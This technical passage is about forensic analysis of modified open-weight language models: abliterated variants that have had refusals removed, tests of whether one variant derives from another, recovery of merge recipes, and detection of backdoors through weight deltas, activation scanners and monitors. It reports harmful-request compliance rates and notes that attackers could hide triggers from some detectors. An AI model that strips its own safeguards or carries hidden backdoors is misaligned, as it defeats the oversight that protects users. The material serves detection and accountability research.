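DreamFast found an even closer match on another model and drew the opposite conclusion. On the card for Qwen3.5-9B, also on FriendliAI, a Heretic variant by trohrbaugh and a variant by huihui-ai have a median edit cosine of 1.0 over 42 shared tensors. HauhauCS's variant scores 0.136 against the same Heretic variant. DreamFast writes that Heretic and Huihui "independently converged on the same refusal direction", but did not test this with repeated runs.

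Two variants could plausibly have similar edits without one being derived from the other. On its page for *qwen3.5-abliterated*, huihui-ai lists Qwen's own model as the base and a public script called remove-refusals-with-transformers as the method. That script and Heretic both take the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, so they could find similar directions. However, DreamFast found no alignment between the Heretic and Huihui variants of the 4B and 27B models in the same family.

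The publication dates do not rule out copying. Featherless' *Qwen3.5-9B-heretic-v2* (2026) dates the Heretic variant to 2 March 2026, and Featherless' *Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated* (2026) dates the Huihui variant to 9 March.

All 42 tensors that Heretic changed are among the 62 that Huihui changed, as they would be if Huihui had been built on top of Heretic. But Huihui changed two output matrices in each of 31 of the model's 32 layers, so almost any edit Heretic made would be to tensors that Huihui also changed. This overlap is therefore very weak evidence of copying.

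The strength of the edits is more informative, but the published numbers conflict. DreamFast lists the size of the change to layer 16 as 4.508 for Heretic and 4.964 for Huihui. If both totals cover the same matrices, Huihui's edit is 10% stronger and isn't a plain copy. Rounding of the weights should then keep the cosine near 0.996, yet DreamFast reports 1.0 on a model card that gives other median cosines to three decimal places. Either DreamFast rounded this cosine more coarsely or the two layer totals cover different matrices.

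Measuring the cosine to five decimal places and the strength of the edit in each matrix could resolve this. If the shared edits agree in strength to within 1%, the makers probably had a file in common. If the strength of Huihui's edits is constant across the layers while that of Heretic's rises and falls, separate edits are much more likely. Until someone checks, independent convergence is a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation.

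### A protocol for a derivation claim

A fair test of whether one variant derives from another can follow six steps:

1. State the exact claim, and choose the base, the noise floor, the measure and the threshold before computing anything for the disputed pair.
2. Run the suspected tool at least 19 times on the same base, with different random seeds and a fixed rule for choosing the result.
3. Measure unrelated variants by other makers, and some variants known to derive from the suspected source.
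4. Compare the disputed pair tensor by tensor.
5. Look for evidence outside the weights, and ask the maker for an explanation.
6. Publish the files, the code and all the comparisons, including those that found nothing.

Fixing the threshold first prevents an investigator from deciding afterwards that whatever looks unusual is the decisive sign. Accounting for the noise floor is just as important. In the Qwen3.5-9B comparison, 24 small tensors had changed in exactly the same way in the Heretic and HauhauCS variants. These would have looked like 24 perfect copies if counted as edits, but DreamFast recognised them as rounding from conversion or saving and excluded them.

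The repeated runs are feasible on a single consumer graphics card. p-e-w reports 45 minutes per run for Llama-3.1-8B, so 19 runs on a model of that size would take about 14 hours. Runs that share a seed count as one run. The runs should use the version of the tool available when the disputed variant appeared. If the maker probably used a modified version, such as Reaper, the baseline should also include runs of that version.

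Unrelated variants show how high the measure can go without copying. In the Pangu dispute, other researchers weakened the case based on a correlation of 0.927 by measuring more pairs of independent models. Known derivatives are just as useful for comparison, but DreamFast's investigation of the Qwen3-4B variant included none. An investigator could apply a second edit to Weidmann's variant, convert the result and compare it with Weidmann's original. This would show whether stacking edits ever produces the disputed pattern, including tensors that return to the base.

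The comparison should list each tensor's cosine, edit strength and top-1 energy. It should also list any tensors that only one variant changed, since these deserve as much attention as matching edits.

Outside evidence, such as upload dates, earlier revisions of the files, search logs and the tool's code, can establish the order of events and sometimes the method. Since version 1.3 (May 2026), Heretic can save a folder with everything needed to rebuild a model byte for byte, according to AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026). A maker accused of copying could publish this folder, and a successful rebuild from the original base would be very strong evidence that the maker didn't need anyone else's weights. Saving the folder is optional, so its absence isn't evidence of copying.

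The published conclusion should say what was allegedly copied. "Derived from Heretic" could mean that a maker used Heretic, modified its code, reused its published settings or started from a Heretic model's weights. Only some of these would be misconduct. A match doesn't justify words such as "stolen", because the licence may have allowed copying or both makers may have used a third file.

For the Qwen3-4B variant, it is fair to say that HauhauCS's edits resemble Weidmann's more closely than the edits from four fresh Heretic runs do. A separate run of Heretic or a related tool could explain the resemblance, and the seven unedited tensors are evidence that the weights were not copied.

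## Separating merged and stacked modifications

One delta can contain several people's edits. If a maker blended two variants, or edited a file that someone else had already edited, subtracting the base gives the combined change. Its size, footprint and rank may match neither contribution.

Both combinations are sums, which makes them possible to take apart. For a merge whose shares λᵢ add up to 1, *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on models for Thai and finance, gives the identity

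W_merge = Σ λᵢWᵢ = W_base + Σ λᵢΔᵢ

A merge's delta is the weighted sum of its parents' deltas. A stacked variant's delta is Δ₁ + D, where Δ₁ is the earlier edit at full strength and D is whatever the later maker changed.

### Recovering the shares of a merge

Suppose two weights are (5, 5) in the base, (5.2, 5) in one parent, (5, 5.1) in the other and (5.12, 5.04) in the merge. Shares of 0.6 for the first parent and 0.4 for the second reproduce the merge exactly. A very different set of shares, 0.76 for the base, 0.35 for the first parent and −0.1 for the second, also reproduces it exactly, although these shares sum to 1.01 instead of 1.

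A real tensor has millions of weights, so only one set of shares fits best. But the candidates' weights are nearly parallel, so small calculation errors can shift the shares drastically. Bin Adil and Aamir report that an unconstrained fit on raw weights returns noise.

Their tool, modelDNA, requires the shares to add up to 1. If x₀ is the base, y the merge and βᵢ the share of parent xᵢ, the base's share is 1 − Σβᵢ. Putting that into the weighted sum and moving x₀ to the left gives

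y − x₀ = Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

Every term is now a delta. In the example, the parents' deltas are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the merge's is (0.12, 0.04). The first weight gives the first parent's share, 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6, and the second weight gives the second parent's, 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4. These sum to 1, so the base's share is 0. If the merge's delta were (0.06, 0.02), the parents' shares would be 0.3 and 0.2, and the base's would be 0.5.

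The samples that modelDNA takes to find a base are enough for this fit, because a merge's sample is the same weighted sum of its parents' samples.

The regression works well when the parents' deltas point in different directions, as they usually do. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compared public fine-tunes of two Llama models and two Qwen3 models and found that the cosines between their deltas were concentrated near zero. Models fine-tuned on the same data can have much more similar deltas. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) measured a mean cosine of 0.41 between the deltas of such models.

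With two parents, a cosine of ρ between their deltas multiplies the random error in the estimated shares by 1/√(1 − ρ²). Even a cosine of 0.41 does little harm, because it multiplies the error by only 1.1. At 0.95 the factor is 3.2, and above that modelDNA warns that the data barely determine how to divide the shares between the two parents.

### Tests on published recipes

Many developers merge models with the program mergekit, and some publish the settings they used. Bin Adil and Aamir checked modelDNA against two sets of published settings.

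NeuralPipe-7B-slerp blends two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B by slerp, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. For models this similar, the arc and the line almost coincide. In the attention matrices, one parent's share changes with depth, from 0 in the first layer through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 to 1 in the last. In the feed-forward matrices, the two parents' shares are swapped.

The attention shares, fitted layer by layer, had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve, and the largest error was 0.048. The feed-forward shares had a correlation of 0.970. Their one visible error was in the first layer, where the parents are nearly identical, so almost any shares fit equally well.

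A single fit to the whole model gave shares of 0.644 and 0.356, but the shares within the model range from 0 to 1. Other merging methods vary the shares even more finely. *Darwin Family* (2026) gives every tensor its own mixing ratio, so an investigator should fit each tensor separately before averaging.

The second recipe, for Monarch-7B, combines three related fine-tunes with DARE-TIES. Here DARE keeps a random 60% of each parent's changes and scales them up to make up for the ones it drops. TIES resolves conflicts where the parents changed a weight in opposite directions. The published shares are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, so the largest error was 0.011. It gave the base a share of −0.01.

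These are good results, but they come from one merge per method. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that DARE and TIES add scatter to the fit without biasing the shares. This holds for DARE because a change d becomes d/0.6 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to d. TIES selects changes by their sign, so the same argument doesn't apply.

Results from *Stemma*, a research prototype that also recovers merge recipes from sampled weights, suggest that TIES merges are harder to recover. On four test merges, its mean error in the shares was 0.0004 for DARE, 0.027 for slerp and 0.126 for two TIES merges. It never identified a false parent, but it found only 58% of the true parents of the TIES merges. Stemma's decomposition differs from modelDNA's, so part of that error may come from the tool.

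### When a good fit is evidence of a merge

A close reconstruction doesn't show that a model is a merge, because all the candidates share a base. The reconstruction of NeuralPipe had a cosine similarity of 0.99996 with the real model, but almost any mixture of its relatives would also score very high.

modelDNA therefore measures how much better the mixture fits than the best single candidate does. This *gain* is the share of the single candidate's residual that the mixture removes. It is close to 1 for an exact merge, around 0.4 for a merge that someone later fine-tuned, and was 0.78 for the whole-model fit of NeuralPipe.

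A model that isn't a merge can still score about 0.25. Bin Adil and Aamir saw this when one of the candidates was a separate fine-tune of the same base, and they attribute it to chance improvement from adding an irrelevant second parent. A more specific reason is that averaging the candidates moves the mixture back towards the base, which can bring it closer to the model. Suppose the model and two candidates are unrelated fine-tunes of one base, with perpendicular deltas of length 1. The squared distance from the model to either candidate is 1 + 1 = 2. A half-and-half mixture of the candidates has a delta with a squared length of 0.5, so its squared distance from the model is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is 25% less.

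modelDNA declares a merge only when the gain is at least 0.30, just above this level. By the same arithmetic, three unrelated candidates would give a gain of 33%, so the threshold may be too low for longer lists. Adding the base to the list and treating it as a possible single parent solves the problem. The squared distance from the model to the base is 1, and no mixture of unrelated candidates improves on that.

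Monarch's gain was only 0.219, below the threshold, so modelDNA classified the result as ambiguous even though the recovered shares were nearly right. The random selection in DARE left scatter that no mixture could explain. At a density of 60%, the scatter in one parent's delta is 82% as long as the delta (√(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 0.82). Two of Monarch's parents also have deltas with a correlation of 0.987, so either one alone accounts for much of the merge.

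Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would have identified Monarch as a merge, but it would also have labelled ordinary fine-tunes as merges. Reporting the shares and the gain together is better.

### Fitting an earlier edit inside a later one

The same regression can test whether one variant was built on another. For each tensor that the suspected earlier variant changed, the investigator finds the regression slope s between its delta Δ₁ and the later variant's delta Δ₂, then examines the remainder:

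R = Δ₂ − sΔ₁

If the later maker started from the earlier file and made unrelated changes, s should be close to 1 in each of these tensors. Then R is roughly the later maker's own edit, and its singular values can indicate the method.

Adding the fine-tuning delta with rows (4, 1.5) and (−3, 2) to the small abliteration delta from the opening example, with rows (−3, 0) and (−4, 0), gives a combined delta with rows (1, 1.5) and (−7, 2). Its singular values are about 7.3 and 1.7, which don't match those of either edit, so an SVD of the combined delta doesn't reveal either one. The regression separates them, giving s = (−3 × 1 + −4 × −7) / 25 = 1 and an R that is exactly the fine-tuning delta.

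The slope matters more than the cosine here. The cosine between the abliteration and the combined delta is 0.67, and it would fall to 0.2 if the later training were five times as long as the earlier edit. The slope would still be 1. Real training may overlap slightly with the earlier edit, however, and the regression magnifies that overlap:

s = 1 + c × ‖D‖ / ‖Δ₁‖

where c is the cosine between D and Δ₁. With a later change five times as long, a cosine of 0.02 gives a slope of 1.1 and a cosine of 0.1 gives 1.5. Fitting the same earlier edit to unrelated fine-tunes of the base shows how large this effect is. Their slopes should scatter around 0.

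The rank of R, the residual after the fit, should also be consistent with the later maker's stated method. A strong rank-one component in R along the abliterated direction suggests that the candidate was the wrong Heretic run or that someone abliterated the model twice. Tensors with a slope of 0 are evidence against stacking, as with the seven Heretic edits missing from HauhauCS's variant.

Reversing the regression helps establish the order. In the small example, scaling the combined delta to fit the abliteration gives a slope of 25 / 56.25, or 0.44. The slope is below 1 because the stacked variant contains the whole simpler edit plus other changes. Both makers could still have started from a third file that contained the first edit.

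*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to decide which of two models came first. The directions from a parent to two separately trained children are usually unrelated. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child are similar, because both include the step back to the parent. If the children's changes are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two directions is 0 when measured from the parent and 0.71 when measured from a child.

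This test identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models, and it correctly ordered all five sequences of successive fine-tunes. It is less suited to light edits. If the child's change is a tenth as long as the third model's, the cosine from the child is only 0.10, which is easy to confuse with ordinary overlap between fine-tunes.

If an abliteration removed a direction r at full strength, the final weights can show whether it was applied before or after fine-tuning. If it was applied after, the final matrix W' has no output along r, so rᵀW' is zero apart from rounding. Fine-tuning after the abliteration will normally reintroduce a component along r.

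### A Heretic edit under a role-play fine-tune

Abliterlitics describes deckard, one of the 23 variants of Gemma 4 E4B, as a Heretic abliteration followed by a role-play fine-tune. Its maker describes the sibling deckard-expresso the same way. The abliteration can't be identified from which tensors changed, because the same 294 tensors changed in distill and claude-distill, neither of which had been abliterated.

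The behavioural tests do separate them:

| Model | Harmful requests complied with (of 400) | GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Gemma 4 E4B | 123 | 87.0 |
| heretic | 382 | 88.2 |
| deckard | 382 | 80.2 |
| distill | 138 | 83.3 |
| claude-distill | 160 | 69.8 |

Deckard complies as often as heretic, a variant with only a Heretic edit, but like the two distillations, it has lost mathematical ability. This fits the maker's account of Deckard but doesn't prove it, since training on conversations without refusals could also have made it comply.

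Abliterlitics hasn't published a stacking regression for deckard, but the files needed for one are public. Three variants in the set (coder3101, heretic-std and heretic) contain only Heretic edits to attention output matrices. If deckard's maker started from one of them, regressing deckard's delta on that variant's delta should give a slope near 1 in every layer the variant changed. Distill and claude-distill can serve as controls, with slopes near 0.

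The maker may instead have used a Heretic edit that isn't in the set. In that case it's possible that none of the three fits, and the best remaining evidence would be a direction that recurs among the left singular vectors of deckard's output matrices but not among those of the controls.

Sdft's description also claims a Heretic ancestor, but the model refuses as often as the unmodified one. Slopes near 1 would mean that the abliteration is still in the weights and that later training restored the refusals. If no known Heretic edit fits, the maker may have started from a different file than the one described.

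### Where the regression fails

Missing parents are the most serious difficulty, because the regression can only divide a model among the candidates it is given. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch. When the candidate list contained Monarch and two unrelated models, modelDNA assigned Monarch a share of 1.000 and correctly reported a single parent. When the list contained Monarch's own ancestors but not Monarch, one of them received a share of 0.44. The low gain prevented a false merge verdict, but the shares alone would have wrongly suggested that AlphaMonarch-7B was merged directly from Monarch's ancestors.

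Subtracting the wrong base can make unrelated parents look correlated, just as it inflates the cosines between edits. *Altair-Nidhogg* subtracted one fine-tune from two others that differed from it only in their random seed. The two differences had a cosine of 0.50 because both contained the subtracted model's change. If a merge is an exact average of its parents, their estimated shares are still correct, because the shares add up to 1 and the subtracted model cancels out. In a task-arithmetic merge, the true base usually makes up part of the total, so subtracting the wrong base distorts the parents' shares.

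Some merges stack blocks of layers from several models, which changes the number of layers. modelDNA rejects these merges because layer 20 of the merge may correspond to layer 12 of a parent. An investigator would first have to compare each layer with every layer of the candidate parents to find its source.

Heavy later training weakens the evidence more gradually. Suppose someone merges two equally long, perpendicular deltas half and half, then trains the result further in an unrelated direction. If t is the length of the later change relative to either parent's delta, and the residuals are squared lengths, the gain is

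gain = 0.5 / (0.5 + t²)

The gain is 0.67 for t = 0.5 and 0.33 for t = 1, and it falls below modelDNA's threshold at about t = 1.08. The fitted shares can still be right at that point, but the gain no longer distinguishes the model from an ordinary fine-tune.

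## What the shape of an edit says about behaviour

The size and rank of an edit predict a model's behaviour poorly when comparing edits made by different methods. Size is a better predictor among edits made by the same method, and an edit's directions sometimes reveal its subject.

### KL divergence and lost refusals

Before each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. *KL divergence* measures how far a variant's probabilities have moved from the base's. If p(t) is the base's probability for token t and q(t) is the variant's,

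KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 if the two models agree exactly. If the base gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the variant gives each 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

Abliterlitics computes this for the first token of the reply to each of 100 harmless prompts and takes the mean. A low value means the variant starts its answers to ordinary requests much as the base does. It doesn't measure refusals or differences later in an answer. Values from different sources are often not comparable. For the abliterix variant of Gemma 4 E4B, the model card gives 0.0006, while Abliterlitics measured 0.0536.

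Three variants of Gemma 4 12B show how loosely the weights and the behaviour are connected:

| Variant | Changed tensors | Mean relative edit size | Effective rank | Harmful requests complied with (of 400) | Mean KL | Median KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| huihui | 12 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 359 | 0.843 | 0.084 |
| prithiv | 56 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 290 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| obliteratus | 144 | 2.6% | 8.2 | 243 | 0.532 | 0.128 |

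The unmodified model complied with 84 requests. Huihui's 12 rank-one edits removed more refusals than obliteratus's 144 broader edits. They also changed the outputs on harmless prompts more on average, but less on the typical prompt. A minority of prompts raises huihui's average, since the 50 least affected of the 100 prompts together contribute at most 4.2 of the total KL divergence of 84.3. Prithiv's edits have the same rank as huihui's and are nearly the same size, but their mean KL divergence is one-thirteenth of huihui's.

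The pattern is no clearer across all ten abliterations of this model. Compliance has a rank correlation of −0.31 with the number of changed tensors, 0.20 with mean relative edit size and −0.05 with KL divergence. With ten models, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation weaker than about 0.65. However, every maker was trying to remove refusals and presumably adjusted the edit until it worked, which could hide a relationship that would appear if someone varied the edit size deliberately.

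There is a simple reason why size can mislead. A rank-one delta with singular value σ, left vector u and right vector v changes a layer's output for the input x by

σ (v · x) u

A rank-one edit σuvᵀ with σ = 0.1, v = (1, 0) and u of unit length has a Frobenius norm of 0.1. It changes the layer's output by a vector of length 1 when the input is (10, 0), but has no effect when the input is (0, 10). The norm doesn't measure this dependence on the input. The effect on the model's behaviour also depends on how later layers use u, which the norm doesn't measure either.

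### How much of a difference is noise

Behavioural tests have their own errors. Even trevorjs and infinimind, the bit-for-bit identical pair, scored 397 and 394 of 400. When Abliterlitics tested one Gemma 4 12B variant twice with the same settings, the verdicts agreed on 96.5% of requests, so about 14 of 400 changed. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the total typically shifts by about √14, or roughly four requests.

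The gap of 116 between huihui and obliteratus is far too large to be repeat-run noise, but a ranking that separates two variants by three or four requests means little. The scoring method can affect the result more than repeat-run noise does. A keyword classifier put huihui's compliance at 76.5%, while a language model that read the full responses put it at 89.8%.

### Size within one method

For small edits of the same kind, KL divergence should grow roughly as the square of the edit's size, as it did in the three Heretic trials on Qwen3-VL-4B.

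Huihui-ai edited two Qwen3.5 models, one much more heavily than the other. DreamFast's report on the 4B model, which FriendliAI hosts, gives a relative edit size of 9.97%, compared with 2.41% for the 2B model. The KL divergence was 3.65 for the 4B model and 0.044 for the 2B model, and the 4B variant lost 5.9 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The 4B edit was about 4.1 times as large, so the square rule predicts 17 times the KL divergence, but the actual figure was 83 times. The rule fails for large edits, and the two base models may also differ in sensitivity.

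On Qwen3.5-4B itself, the total size of the edit predicts the damage fairly well, even for different makers. Multiplying the number of changed tensors by the square of the mean relative edit size (in per cent) gives:

| Variant | Changed tensors | Relative edit size | Number × size² | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HauhauCS | 83 | 1.10% | 100 | 0.022 |
| Heretic | 29 | 2.52% | 184 | 0.040 |
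| Huihui | 120 | 9.97% | 11,928 | 3.65 |

The same calculation fails on Gemma 4 12B, where huihui has the smallest total of the ten abliterations and the second-highest mean KL divergence.

DreamFast illustrates the importance of size with two Gemma 4 E4B variants, sdft and obliteratus, which change the same 381 tensors but differ 7.5-fold in mean edit norm. Abliterlitics measured a KL divergence of 1.10 for obliteratus, the larger edit, which also lost 21 points on GSM8K. Sdft had a KL divergence of 0.0017 and still refuses as often as the base. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because sdft is a fine-tune and obliteratus is an abliteration. Another variant, heretic-std, had an even lower KL divergence than sdft (0.0012) but complied with 364 of 400 harmful requests.

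Someone who can repeat the training can make a controlled comparison. *SilentCall* (2026) compares fine-tunes that contain a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on, with benign fine-tunes made by the same recipe without the poisoned half of the data. It measures drift by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a tensor's weights before and after training. The poisoned models drifted 2.20 times as far as the benign ones for Qwen3-4B and 1.46 times as far for Qwen3-8B. The extra data could cause more drift, so a fair comparison also has to match the number of training steps. For a downloaded variant with an unknown recipe, there is no matching benign fine-tune to compare it with.

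### Monitoring the directions of a delta

A delta's directions carry information about content that its size lacks. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the left singular vectors of the o_proj and down_proj deltas to monitor a running model:

1. Subtract the base and take the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each of these two matrices, which gives 40 directions per layer.
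2. Run ordinary conversations through the variant, and record the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction.
3. Flag any later input that falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The false-alarm rate falls as more conversations arrive. If n inputs come from the same source, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The true rate should be lower, because the bound counts an input more than once if it is extreme in several directions.

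Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine groups of models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. It flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions in eight groups, with false-alarm rates below 1%, and 67% in the ninth. Their introduction nevertheless gives the range for all nine as 93% to 100%. They attribute the lower figure to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations, and report that the monitor did much better with different words. For models trained to forget a topic, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of completions about that topic.

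They also used the directions to investigate official chat models. They ran a million conversations through each of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations at the extremes of each direction. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, compared with two for Llama and one for OLMo. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had both the most emoji directions and the highest emoji use, but the counts did not put the other two models in the right order.

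Such an investigation requires text as well as weights. It can't reveal a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations, and a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger is unlikely to occur there by accident.

### Turning directions into words

A direction can also be interpreted without conversations, by multiplying it by the model's output matrix. This gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the direction promotes. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) applied this method to the directions from *Watch the Weights*. They also tried a version that first estimates how the later layers will transform each direction.

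In 11 of 12 settings with backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, the improved version of the method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens. For a model that brought up whales after a trigger, it ranked a whale-related word first, while the plain version ranked one 28th. Measuring these ranks requires knowing which word to look for, whereas an investigator would have to recognise it in a list that also contains unrelated tokens.

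Their control models are particularly relevant to uncensored variants. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but learned to always refuse. For the LoRA version, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Finding refusal words in a delta therefore shows that training affected refusal, but not whether it strengthened or weakened it. The left singular vector alone can't show which, because its sign is arbitrary.

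Comparing models' outputs can reveal backdoors that reading their weights misses. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested backdoors that made generated code contact a different web host. A language model was given a description of the intended change and a one-page list of the tokens that the delta affected most. It found 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, but found none of 48 backdoored LoRAs. When it instead read a comparison of the base and modified models' outputs on six example tasks, it found 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 LoRAs.

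In some cases the weights also reveal a backdoor's trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token by how strongly a delta responded to it. The top token was part of the real trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method worked only when the delta was compared with several clean fine-tunes of the same base, because the raw rankings of even two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The ranking finds a trace of the trigger rather than the weights that make the backdoor work, since the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their base values. An attacker who trained against the method could also hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

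### Projecting a delta onto a known direction

If someone has already measured a direction for a property such as refusal or hedging in the base model, an investigator can test whether a variant's maker removed it. For a unit direction r and the delta Δ of a writer matrix, the test computes

share = ‖rᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

This is the part of the delta's squared length that lies along r. It is 1 if the maker removed exactly r and nothing else, and about 1/d for a random direction, or 0.026% in Gemma 4 12B. The strength and sign of the change come from the base matrix W:

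a = −(rᵀΔ) · (rᵀW) / ‖rᵀW‖²

A positive a means that the edit reduced what the matrix writes along r, and a negative one means that it increased it.

In the earlier worked example, W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the delta has rows (−1.8, −1.2) and (−2.4, −1.6). For r = (0.6, 0.8), rᵀΔ is (−3, −2) and rᵀW is (3, 2). The share is 13/13 = 1, and a is also 1, so the maker removed r at full strength. For the candidate direction (1, 0), the share is 4.68/13 = 0.36. When a delta has rank one, the share equals the squared cosine between the candidate and the removed direction, which here is 0.6².

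This test could distinguish the treadon-disin variant of Gemma 4 E4B, whose maker targeted hedging, from variants that target refusals. The result depends on how well the known direction represents the property, so the investigator should run the same projection on a few fine-tunes that aren't supposed to affect that property. A low share doesn't show that refusals survived, because training can change behaviour through other directions.

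### What activations add

Activations show what an edit does to real inputs, including the effects of all the layers in between. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that runs pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless requests through a model. The first test, which doesn't need the base model, measures how far apart the two groups' activations are in standard deviations and flags a separation below 3.5. The second compares the direction between the groups with the same direction in a clean copy, and fails the model if the cosine between the two directions is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%.

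Three modified models gave different results:

- An abliterated Llama-3.1-8B failed the first test. Its separation was 3.33, compared with 5.67 for the original, and its direction had a cosine of 0.55 with the original's.
- An abliterated Gemma-2-9B passed the first test at 4.54, close to the original's 4.66. Messenger reports that only the comparison of directions caught it.
- DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, passed both tests but complied with nearly all of 20 harmful requests.

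The second result is less well supported than Messenger suggests. At the layer where the original Gemma separates the requests best, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the variant would pass the stated rule there. The evidence for detection comes from other layers, where the cosine fell as low as 0.70.

The maker of the Gemma variant found that the usual edit worked differently on Gemma 2, which normalises a block's output before adding it to the residual stream. This normalisation also affects the projection test. It multiplies each coordinate i by a learned factor gᵢ, so to keep r out of the stream, a maker has to remove the direction with entries gᵢrᵢ from the matrix. On such a model, an investigator should project the delta onto both r and this scaled direction.

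Across 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.546, so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The individual measurements are also imprecise, with a typical 95% confidence interval 3.4 standard deviations wide, and 26 of 42 intervals included the threshold of 3.5. The first test classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when the thresholds for each model were recalculated from the other 13.

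Weight comparisons and activation tests can each catch what the other misses. DarkIdol passed both activation tests, but subtracting Llama's weights would show that someone had changed it. The official Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 failed the first test and complied with 95% of the harmful requests, although nobody had uncensored it. Comparing its weights with the official release would show no edit, so the comparison would not reveal this behaviour.

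### Side effects of abliteration

Removing refusals can alter unrelated behaviour. On GSM8K, the huihui variant of Gemma 4 12B failed to finish its reasoning on 24% of problems, compared with 8% for the base, according to Abliterlitics. On the problems it finished, it scored 88.0%, almost the same as the base's 88.7%, so its arithmetic was intact. The rank and size of its 12 edits gave no sign that it would get stuck more often.

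An experiment from July 2026 measured the side effects of abliteration on a task that causes no refusals. It collected 21,600 predictions of whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks. The models were Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each in its original form and in an abliterated version by the same maker. The prompt and software were identical, so the edit was meant to be the only difference within each pair.

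The abliterated models predicted rises more often than their base models, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The researchers had registered this outcome in advance. In exploratory analyses, the abliterated models also gave longer justifications and used fewer words of uncertainty when criticising their own answers. None of the models showed real forecasting skill.

Abliteration made Gemma express less confidence and Qwen express more. Even an investigator who had identified the method and the maker from the weights could not have predicted this side effect without running the models.
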